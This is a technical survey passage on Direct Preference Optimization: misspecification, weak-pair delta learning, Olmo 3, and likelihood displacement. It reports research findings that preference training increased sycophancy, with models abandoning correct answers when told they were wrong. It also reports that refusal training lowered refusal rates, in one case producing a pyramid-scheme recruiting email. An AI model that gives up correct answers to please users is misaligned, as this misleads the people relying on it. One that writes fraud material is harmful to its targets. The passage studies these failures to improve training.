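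Small datasets make uncertain preferences look deterministic. If a pair has only one label, one response wins every recorded comparison. Three independent judges who each prefer A with probability 0.8 will all choose A 51% of the time, and when they do, the best fit to their labels is that A always wins. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage training is less affected because developers regularize the reward model, which makes it underfit and keeps the reward gap finite.

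IPO was designed to keep the penalty for moving away from the reference model effective even when judges always prefer the same response. For example, if the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5 and judges always prefer the first, DPO moves the first response's probability toward 1 however strong the penalty is. IPO gives it a probability of 0.622 when the penalty strength τ is 1, and 0.512 when τ is 10.

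In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) worked out which policies minimize the DPO loss. They assumed that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can set each response's probability freely. The loss then reaches its lowest value whenever every rejected response has a probability of zero and every chosen one has a probability above zero, however small. In the four-response example, a policy that gave A a probability of 10^−6, B a probability of 10^−60 and D nearly all the rest would have a loss of 0.000004.

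They call this an odd form of overfitting, because the model could learn almost never to write anything like the good responses in its training data. Beta can slow the model's approach to such a solution but doesn't rule it out. They argue that the assumptions are fairly realistic, because preference datasets usually have one label or a few per pair and models have billions of parameters.

Such minimizers exist, but training doesn't necessarily find them. In the four-response example, gradient descent with one parameter per response would make A more likely, and developers usually stop training long before the loss reaches zero. However, Fisch and colleagues found a simple model in which DPO does shift probability in the wrong direction, toward repetitions of the token that most distinguishes the chosen response from the rejected one. The model treats a response as a bag of words, with one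 parameter per token.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, raise a doubt about the derivation itself. They prove that the same DPO loss also follows from a different objective, in which the penalty covers only the responses that appear in the dataset for that prompt. If some unseen response has a reward r_max at least as high as theirs, the best policy under this objective gives each response in the data

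π(y) = π_ref(y) × e^((r(y) − r_max)/β − 1)

The margin between A and B is still r(A) − r(B), so the loss is the same for this policy and the intended one. But the exponent is never above −1, so both chosen and rejected responses fall to at most 37% of their reference probability. A would drop from 0.30 to 0.11 or less. Of policies one and two, only the second is consistent with that limit.

### When DPO and the reward objective agree

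Enough comparisons can determine the missing level. Suppose the data also contain a pair in which judges chose A over D. The loss on this pair is 0.668 for policy one and 0.926 for policy two, so the two policies no longer tie. In general, three margins that link all four responses determine every ratio between their probabilities, and the level follows because the probabilities must add up to one.

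Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and the reward objective have the same optimum under ideal conditions: the comparisons cover every response the reference model could write, the preferences follow Bradley–Terry with finite rewards, the data are unlimited, and the model can represent any distribution. Fisch and colleagues prove a similar result, also with full coverage, for a squared loss that matches the gaps in implicit reward to those of a known reward function. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that even under ideal conditions, DPO and training on the reward objective can approach their shared solution along different paths and at different speeds.

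Real datasets have perhaps two responses per prompt, out of 10^1000 or more possible ones. Comparisons on other prompts help because the network generalizes, but how much they help has to be measured. According to *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025), the error bound for DPO with a simple class of models requires data that cover every policy in the class. Reward-based reinforcement learning on a fixed dataset can work with data that cover only one good policy, if it is pessimistic, meaning that it lowers its estimates of rewards that the data leave uncertain.

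### Preferences that the model can't fit

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) describes DPO as a projection that selects, from the implicit rewards the network can express, those that best match the preference data. If the network can't express the true reward, the result depends on which pairs appear most often in the dataset, and even unlimited clean data wouldn't correct the error.

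Their example has three responses with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. It starts at θ = 0, where each response has probability one third, and can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first response and the third. Judges prefer the first, and DPO raises θ until the margin between them is 1, the true difference. With beta at 1, θ becomes 1, and the probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The second response, which is the best, loses most of its probability, and the average reward drops from 2.00 to 1.85, although every label came from the correct reward function. If the comparisons are mostly between the first response and the second, θ becomes −0.5 and the average reward rises to 2.20.

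Reinforcement learning on the true rewards would avoid the mistake, because it accounts for θ's effect on all three responses. At the starting point, lowering θ raises the average reward. The better response also becomes less likely here while a worse one becomes more likely, which is a more serious failure than both responses in a pair becoming less likely.

A language model has billions of parameters instead of one, but the number of possible responses is far larger, so the restriction still applies. Its practical effect is harder to determine. Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset to each training response's implicit reward to absorb what the network can't represent. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after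 AuxDPO. The gain is large, but the offsets might also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

A bigger network can shrink this kind of error, but not the error that arises when the preferences themselves don't follow Bradley–Terry. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) study that second error in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. They add up the log-odds of the judges' preferences around a triangle of responses (A over B, B over C, and C over A). Under Bradley–Terry the sum is always zero. For the earlier example of two mixed groups of raters (60%, 70% and 84.7%), it is 0.405 + 0.847 − 1.711 = −0.46. Wills and colleagues average the square of this sum over triangles and prove that, under some boundedness conditions, the lowest loss DPO can reach exceeds the ideal by an amount proportional to that average, however large the network.

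They also prove that a model whose loss is close to the ideal must rank pairs almost as accurately as possible. Accuracy here is the share of comparisons in which training has raised the preferred response's probability relative to the other's. It falls short of the maximum by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, so an excess of 0.02 allows a shortfall of up to 0.2. Policies one and two both reach the maximum accuracy on the pair of A and B.

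## Choosing the pairs: how good must the chosen response be?

In SFT, the model learns to imitate its examples, so they should be at least as good as what it already writes. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, so perhaps neither has to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak response to an even weaker one, even if imitating the weak response would make it worse.

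### Weak pairs in controlled tests

Geng and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses from many models with ratings from GPT-4. They removed every response from models that ranked near or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between answers, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.5 with DPO, but fell to 56.1 with SFT on the same chosen responses. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO and fell to 54.0 with SFT.

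In another test, the 8B model being trained wrote the chosen responses and the 3B model wrote the rejected ones, so the chosen responses were no better than what the 8B model could already produce. DPO raised the average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the model's own responses lowered it to 62.7, and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but the drop with reversed labels suggests that the gain depended on which responses were labeled as chosen.

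In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that weak pairs also work for a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. They trained Nemotron-8B to prefer a 7B model's solutions to a 3B model's, without checking any answers. Its mathematics scores improved about as much as they did with pairs from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, where a program had checked which answers were correct. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made Nemotron-8B worse.

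In another experiment, Lee and colleagues sampled solutions from a single model and built pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. All four combinations raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. They conclude that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But some of the gain may also come from training on such solutions at all, regardless of which one is labeled as chosen. A run with random labels would help separate these explanations.

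### A direction with no stopping point

Geng and colleagues also tested a property that a program can count. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on responses with a fixed number of bold sections, then counted the bold sections in its answers to new prompts.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 9 sections | 24.6 |
| SFT on responses with 3 sections | 4.4 |
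| SFT on responses with 2 sections | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 sections preferred to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 sections preferred to 3 | 6.1 |

The model normally writes more than three sections, so SFT on three-section responses lowered the number of sections it wrote. DPO on the same responses, paired with two-section responses, raised the number to 81.1. In one example, the trained model put almost every word in bold.

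The pairs show that more bold sections are better, but not how many are enough. The training data had no responses with 81 sections, so none were among the rejected responses, and no term in the loss directly lowered their probability. By contrast, the SFT loss on responses with three sections is lowest for a model that writes three, though SFT can overshoot too, as the result for nine sections shows. Geng and colleagues also picked the training settings that did best on validation data, which probably favored extreme results because more sections counted as better.

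Going beyond the examples helps when the two responses differ in correctness, but does harm when they differ in a trait like boldface or caution, where a small increase may be good but a large one is bad.

### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier. Each input x is a list of random numbers. A true vector θ* gives x the label 1 if the product θ*·x is zero or more, and 0 otherwise. Every model is also a vector that labels inputs in this way, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to θ*:

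accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

A student with 80% accuracy is 36° away from θ*. Two teachers with accuracies of 70% and 60% are 54° and 72° away. For every input, the student learns to prefer the better teacher's label to the weaker teacher's. The proof uses the plain loss −(log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)), and each training step moves the student by a multiple of

(chosen label − rejected label) × x

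If the teachers agree on an input, the step is zero. Averaged over many inputs, the steps point along the better teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's, with both scaled to length one. Splitting each vector into a part along θ* and a remainder gives

better teacher = 0.588 θ* + errors

weaker teacher = 0.309 θ* + errors

difference = 0.279 θ* + errors

The coefficients are the cosines of the angles. The coefficient of the difference is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however bad both are. The errors can still harm the student if they reinforce its mistakes, but the two rarely align in a space with many dimensions. For these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs can improve the student.

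The guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training. If the errors of the student and both teachers are all at right angles to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at only about 80.2%, and unlimited training lowers it to 57%, below both teachers. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction, most of the error cancels and unlimited training leaves the student at 85%. Models from the same family may share many errors, which could be one reason pairing them works.

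### The quality floor and the useful gap

Geng and colleagues then tried weak pairs in a full training recipe, Tülu 3 from the Allen Institute for AI. In the original recipe, a pool that includes models of around 70B parameters writes the responses and GPT-4o rates them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but had one small model write every chosen response and the next smaller model in its family write every rejected one. They used no judge and assumed that the larger model's response was better. When they later had GPT-4o label their best dataset, its labels matched theirs for 80.5% of the pairs.

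| Preference data | Chosen generator's own average | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu-3-8B-SFT) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | mixed pool | 63.0 |

The averages cover eleven benchmarks. Pairs from the 3B and 1.5B Qwen models matched the original data, although the 3B model is only about as good as the model being trained. The recipe also worked on a second starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which scored 55.0 with it and 54.8 with its original preference data.

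Geng and colleagues tested how large the gap must be by building 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen models ranging from 0.5B to 72B parameters. GPT-4o rated samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55 points, then leveled off.

Chosen responses from the 1.5B model still helped, even though that model is 11.4 points weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, but they helped less than the gap between chosen and rejected responses would predict. Once the model generating the chosen responses was about as good as the model being trained, using a better generator added little. SFT on Qwen responses helped only when the generator was stronger than the model being trained. Even SFT on the 72B model's responses gained less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model.

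Two datasets in which the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and a 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones made the model worse. The gap was small, and both responses lost probability during training. Similarity between the responses is one known cause of this drop. Geng and colleagues suspect that the drop is especially harmful when both responses are much better than what the model can write, because training then suppresses good behavior.

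### The case for better chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses matters far more than the gap. Part of their case is a formula for the ideal result of DPO when chosen and rejected responses come independently from two sources:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y))^(1/β)

Here p_chosen(y) and p_rejected(y) are the probabilities that the chosen source and the rejected source, respectively, write y. If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the formula reduces to p_chosen, so the trained model can only match the chosen source. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the chosen responses limit the result in general.

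But the formula doesn't support such a general limit. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and the reference model is right 80% of the time. The source of the chosen responses is right 60% of the time, and the source of the rejected responses is right 50% of the time. With beta at 1, DPO multiplies the odds of the right answer by (0.6/0.5)/(0.4/0.5) = 1.5, which raises accuracy to 85.7%, well above both sources. With beta at 0.1, the factor is 1.5^10, or about 58, and accuracy reaches 99.6%.

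Their experiments, which also started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, are stronger evidence. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. When the rejected response was always the lowest-ranked, moving the chosen response from second-lowest to top-ranked raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the top-ranked, changing the rejected one moved the win rate only between 33.6% and 36.5%.

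They then found that improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same added 7.1 to 8.7 points, whereas widening the gap with identical chosen responses added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The small effect of the gap may not contradict Geng and colleagues, because even Pan and colleagues' narrowest gaps could have been past the point where the benefit levels off. However, the two teams used different rating scales, so the gaps aren't directly comparable.

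The findings conflict on whether chosen responses better than the model's own bring further gains. Pan and colleagues found large gains, but mostly on AlpacaEval 2. In one of their comparisons, which kept the gap between chosen and rejected responses the same, better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval 2, 3.0 on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and 0.7 on GSM8K (school mathematics). Geng and colleagues averaged results over eleven benchmarks, which would dilute a gain that is large on only one.

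However, Geng and colleagues' weak pairs also did well on AlpacaEval 2. Training on the 3B and 1.5B responses raised the win rate from 12.2% to 36.1%, almost the same as Pan and colleagues' best result without responses from the model being trained. The 3B model that wrote the chosen responses scores only 17.8%, so its performance clearly didn't limit the trained model's. Geng and colleagues had about six times as many prompts available, which may have made up for weaker responses.

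### Responses from the current model

Another option is to sample responses from the model being trained. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give a theoretical argument for doing this in rounds, training on the current pairs and then generating new ones with the improved model. A fixed dataset may miss good responses that the model could write, while fresh samples can cover them as the model improves. Kim, Bai and colleagues also show, in a simplified model of training, that a larger share of good responses strengthens the gradient.

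They and Pan and colleagues both prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a DPO step doesn't change the probability of a response missing from the data. The bold-section test shows how far real networks can depart from this, since no training response had close to 81 sections. Kim and colleagues also observed a response gaining probability because it was similar in meaning to the chosen one.

Sampling only the rejected responses from the current model has a surprising effect. When beta is small, the weight σ(−margin) stays near 0.5 for every pair. The rejected half of the gradient is then proportional to the average of ∇log π(y) over the model's own responses, which is zero:

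Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

When the rejected responses are freshly sampled, the DPO gradient is essentially the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, with a weak pull toward the reference model. Pan and colleagues derived this result and tested it using their best responses as the chosen ones. Continued SFT reached a win rate of 35.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and DPO with fresh rejected responses reached 37.6%. A developer who uses this method therefore needs chosen responses that are worth imitating.

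Smaller amounts of the model's own output can also help. When Pan and colleagues used rejected responses from the model itself in 10% of the pairs, the win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4% with good chosen responses, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% with poor ones. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. With good chosen responses, the score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

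### Adoption in Olmo 3 and its side effects

The Allen Institute for AI adopted weak rejected responses for its next open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the reasoning model worse. The developers then used Qwen3 32B's responses as the chosen ones, paired them with much poorer rejected responses from Qwen3 0.6B, and trained on the pairs with DPO. In the 7B model, this raised the score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest from 57.6 to 62.7 and on the programming test LiveCodeBench from 67.8 to 75.1. Instruction following, measured by IFEval, fell from 77.9 to 75.9. The developers also found that stopping training early was important, as the logistic regression example suggests.

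For the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, they combined such pairs with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, and reported that the two kinds complement each other. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a side effect in the 7B model. When they told it that its correct answer to a factual question was wrong, it switched to an incorrect answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training only on the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs gave a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels on those pairs lowered it to 0.6%.

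The data contain almost nothing that looks like this behavior. Only 11 examples involve a user correcting a fact, and the model doesn't give up a correct answer in any of them. Chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). But Qwen3 32B gives way to such pressure 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Across 15 pairs of generators, the logarithm of the ratio between the two generators' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. This ratio resembles the one in Pan and colleagues' formula, but it applies to a behavior instead of a single response.

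Geng and colleagues saw something similar with safety. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier than the 1.5B model to trick into answering harmful requests. After training on pairs that favored the 3B model's responses, the average score for resisting such tricks dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the models used to generate the pairs explain only part of the decline.

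Model size can also be a poor guide to which response is better. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering test, fell by 1.3 points when it was trained to prefer a 7B search model's responses to those of a 3B model from the same family. The suggested cause is that the two search models had been trained on tasks of different difficulty, so they differed in more than ability.

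Superficial style can predict the labels too. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show that if one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a rule that looks only at a single stylistic feature guesses the label with accuracy

1/2 + |p − q|/2

where p and q are the shares of each model's responses with that feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 70% of its responses and the smaller one in 20%, bullet points alone identify the chosen response 75% of the time. More data doesn't weaken this shortcut.

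Curci and colleagues trained OLMo2-1B-SFT on its original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, and on versions whose responses came from a single pair of models. The original data raised the average score by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 on average. This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' success on the 7B model of the same family, and the reason is unclear. Length may play a part, because the chosen response was longer in more than 80% of Curci and colleagues' Qwen and Gemma pairs, whereas Geng and colleagues' chosen responses were shorter on average. But pairs from OLMo 2 models barely differed in length and still did poorly.

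Using more generators reduces the problem. When Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, three of four trained models improved more than with single pairs of generators, though less than with the judged data. Blank and colleagues found the same advantage for judged pairs from many models. In the official Tülu 3 model, which used such pairs, DPO slightly lowered the rate at which the model gave in to false corrections. When Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses to the same prompts with Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, DPO more than doubled that rate.

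## Checking whether chosen responses lose probability

In two of Geng and colleagues' datasets, the chosen and rejected responses both lost probability during training, and the model got worse. The training loss doesn't show this, because it falls whenever the gap between the two responses widens.

### What to record during training

Computing the DPO loss already produces the log-probabilities of both responses under both models, so a developer can record them separately at almost no extra cost. The log-ratio between the two models shows how far each response has moved. Here is one pair in two possible runs, with beta at 0.1:

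| | Chosen log-probability | Rejected log-probability | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −120 | −125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Run one | −110 | −135 | +10 | −10 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Run two | −140 | −165 | −20 | −40 | 2 | 0.127 |

The chosen response becomes about 22,000 times as likely in run one and about 500 million times less likely in run two, but the margin and the loss are the same in both runs. Reward accuracy, the share of pairs with a positive margin, is also the same. Developers often plot reward accuracy beside the loss, but it depends only on the sign of each pair's margin, so it can reach 100% while every chosen response loses probability.

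A few long responses can dominate the mean change in log-probability, because log-probabilities add up over tokens. A fall of 20 is 0.05 per token in a 400-token response but 1 per token in a 20-token one. It helps to check the median, the change per token, and a histogram of the chosen log-ratios as well. Pipano and colleagues plotted this histogram after one epoch (one pass through the data) of DPO, and it had a tail of extreme falls that a mean would have hidden.

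A developer should also track pairs that the model doesn't train on. *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback and compared its log-probabilities on the test set before and after DPO. The average fell for both chosen and rejected responses while the margin grew, so the fall isn't confined to training examples.

The log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses measure only how likely the model is to write those two responses. To see what it now writes instead, the developer has to save checkpoints and generate answers from each one, using the same prompts and sampling settings.

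### Benign and catastrophic displacement

Razin and colleagues named the problem likelihood displacement. It occurs when training reduces the loss and yet

average of log π_after(chosen) < average of log π_before(chosen)

where the averages run over the pairs in the dataset. The same comparison for one pair tells whether displacement occurred on that pair. The condition on the loss excludes runs that simply failed to train.

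When the chosen response loses probability, other responses gain it. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if the responses that gain are as preferable as the chosen one, for example because they mean the same thing. They call it catastrophic if those responses are substantially worse. Under policy two in the four-response example, A lost most of its probability and D became more likely. This is benign if D rewords A, and catastrophic if D is gibberish.

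### Tests with one prompt and one-token answers

Earlier work had blamed displacement on large numbers of training pairs, responses with many tokens, models too small to fit the data, or the SFT that usually comes before DPO. To test these explanations, Razin and colleagues ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. The prompts asked whether the model would say a given statement. They first trained the models for one epoch of SFT on 1,000 such prompts, with answers like "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never", then for 100 steps of DPO on one prompt, with beta at 0.1. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair of answers and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout.

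| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other forms of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Other forms of "no", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
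| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

Each fall in the table is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over runs. These drops often followed a rise. In OLMo-1B, when "Yes" was chosen over "No", its probability rose by 0.87 in the first five steps. It later lost most of that gain, but at step 100 it was still 0.18 above where it started. This is not displacement under the definition, which compares only the start and the end.

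Llama-3-8B had the largest fall in the chosen response's probability, but the fall was benign. The probability of "Yes" had risen by 0.53 after five steps, but it was almost zero by step 100. By then, the probability of " yes" with a leading space had risen by 0.69, and that of "yes" without the space had risen by 0.26. A reader would see the same answer, but a program that checks for exactly "Yes" would not find a match.

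Results were worse when "No" was the chosen response and "Never" the rejected one, because the model sometimes moved toward the opposite answer. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" gained 0.40 on average in the first five steps and was among the three largest gainers in all eight runs that the team kept. By step 25 this effect had disappeared, and " no" had gained 0.90. Gemma-2B showed the effect less often. After five steps, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the three largest gainers in at most three of its ten runs. When the team skipped the SFT stage, however, "Yes" was among the top three in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40. This effect had also disappeared by step 25.

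The reversal was therefore real but brief. It could still matter, because developers often stop preference training early and might keep a checkpoint saved during the reversal.

These tests show that displacement can occur without many pairs, long responses or prior SFT. In a Llama-3-8B model trained without SFT, the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.94 to 0.10. IPO's fixed target gap didn't prevent displacement either. With IPO, the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell only from 0.99 to 0.95, but the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.88 to 0.01.

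### Refusal training that made models refuse less

Razin and colleagues then tested a realistic task, teaching chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 370 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of such requests. Both models already refused most of these prompts. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote two responses, and a judge model labeled each as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a reward model picked the chosen response.

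Both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. After one epoch of DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts dropped by similar amounts. The training data contained no pairs that rewarded helpfulness at the expense of safety, such as a harmful answer chosen over a refusal.

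One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had written two refusals that differed by a few words, and both ended by offering other help. After being trained to prefer one refusal over the other, the model wrote the email.

The log-probabilities of the chosen responses had fallen steeply, but the size of the fall was a poor measure of harm. The team also trained on a filtered set of the 5% of pairs whose responses were least similar, by a measure based on the model's internal activations. A third set paired refusals with non-refusals that other models had written and people had labeled.

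| Training pairs | Gemma-2B-IT: mean change in chosen log-probability | Llama-3-8B-Instruct: mean change in chosen log-probability | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| Filtered | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose |
| Human-labeled | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |

The fall was nearly the same for Gemma-2B-IT trained on the filtered pairs (45.7) and Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on the original ones (48.1). But Gemma refused more often than before training, while Llama refused less than half as often as before.

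Both results are possible because the refusal rate measures the total probability of all refusals, while the chosen log-probability describes only one exact wording. Suppose a model spreads a probability of 0.8 evenly over 10,000 refusals. Any one of them could become a thousand times less likely without changing the total, as long as other refusals gain what it lost.

The training settings may have made the harm larger than usual, because the team used the highest learning rate at which the loss still fell over the epoch. That rate was five times lower for the human-labeled pairs than for the original pairs, so the data may not explain the whole difference between their results. The team used the same rate for the filtered pairs as for the original ones, so learning rate doesn't confound that comparison.

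### Falls that continue from epoch to epoch

Chosen responses that lose probability early in training may not recover it with more training. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on about 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with beta at 0.01, and tracked each chosen response. Of those that had lost probability after the first epoch, 99.63% lost more in each of the next three.

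The low beta may be part of the reason. Even a gap of 50 between the two log-ratios leaves the weight σ(−margin) at 0.378, so training keeps pushing apart responses that are already widely separated.

The pattern was weaker in a second setting, where the team trained the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. Of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first epoch, 93.72% lost more in the second, but only 35.57% lost probability in all four epochs.

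The summaries also got worse as training went on. GPT-4 compared the trained Llama model's summaries with those of the model before training:

| Epochs of DPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% |
| 4 | 34.7% |

After one epoch, many chosen responses had already lost a lot of probability, but the summaries were about as good as before. The drop in log-probability was an early warning in this run, but it doesn't prove that displacement made the summaries worse later, because training for four epochs with a low beta could harm a model in other ways.

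### When a fall is expected

Some falls follow from where the chosen responses come from. Let p be the distribution that produces the chosen responses for a prompt. Their average log-ratio is

Σ p(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = KL(p, π_ref) − KL(p, π)

The first KL divergence measures how far the reference model is from the source of the chosen responses, and the second measures the same for the trained model. The average rises only if training brings the model closer to that source.

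If the reference model already matches the source, the first term is zero and the average is −KL(π_ref, π), which starts at zero and can't rise above it. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) used this result to explain why implicit rewards decline when the reference model has had SFT on the chosen responses. In its experiments without that SFT, the implicit rewards of chosen responses showed little trend and stayed above zero.

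For example, suppose a reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.5, and each is the chosen response half the time. If training changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, the log-ratios are 0.470 and −0.916. Their average is −0.223, because one log-ratio falls by more than the other rises.

A similar limit applies when the chosen response is the better of two samples from the reference model, as in the refusal experiment. Choosing between two samples can make a response at most twice as likely as it is under the reference model, so KL(p, π_ref) is at most log 2, or about 0.69. The average log-ratio of freshly generated chosen responses can therefore rise by at most that amount, but it can fall without limit.

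DPO does not inevitably lower the likelihood of chosen responses, although *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) presents the KL argument as proof that it does. In Razin and colleagues' runs on human-labeled pairs, the log-probabilities of the chosen responses, which came from other models, rose. The limit in the KL argument applies to the average over all responses the source could produce, but a training set usually has one chosen response per prompt, which the model can memorize. When Razin and colleagues added an SFT term to the loss on the original refusal pairs, the chosen log-probabilities in the training set rose by 20.2 and 28.6.

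A large fall may still be harmful, because the argument predicts only the direction of the change. If the reference model matches the source, the size of the fall equals the KL divergence, so a fall of 50 means the trained model has moved very far from what it used to write.

A chosen response can also have more probability than the preferences justify. Kim and colleagues prove, in a setting that ignores how an update for one response affects others, that a DPO step raises a response's probability only if

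true chance of winning > chance of winning implied by the model

with both chances averaged over the responses it is compared with. Suppose judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, and the model's margin is 1, which implies 73.1%. The next step lowers A, although A is the better response and wins most of its comparisons.

The same can happen when a developer turns a ranking into pairs. The third-best of four responses is the chosen response in one of its three pairs and the rejected response in the other two. All margins are zero when training starts, so the model gives it a 50% chance of winning each pair. That is higher than its actual rate of 33%, so the first step lowers its probability.

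This can't explain a fall when each response appears in only one pair with one label. The chosen response has won every recorded comparison, but the model always implies that its chance of winning is below 100%, so the theorem predicts a rise. Kim and colleagues saw that rise when they took one step on a single pair, but when they took a step on a whole dataset, the probability of many chosen responses fell. They attribute part of this to similarities in meaning between responses, which cause an update for one response to change the probability of others.

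The single-pair result is compatible with Razin and colleagues' one-token tests, since measuring after a single step would also have missed most of the falls there. In several of those runs, the chosen token's probability rose for the first few steps and fell later.

Finally, a developer may want the chosen responses to become less likely. When a weak model wrote them, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments, the trained model should ideally write something better, which is compatible with a drop in the chosen responses' log-probabilities.

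### Ranking failure is a different problem

A model can also fail to rank the chosen response above the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the chosen response at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Reward accuracy measures only whether the chosen response has gained probability relative to the rejected one since the start of training.

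Most of the preference-trained models in that paper had ranking accuracies below 60%. On one dataset, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 42% of the pairs correctly by total log-probability and 54% by average log-probability per token. Length accounts for some of the difference, since chosen responses are often longer, which lowers their totals. A model that fit the DPO objective perfectly would have reached 99% and 98%, respectively, taking the median over a range of betas.

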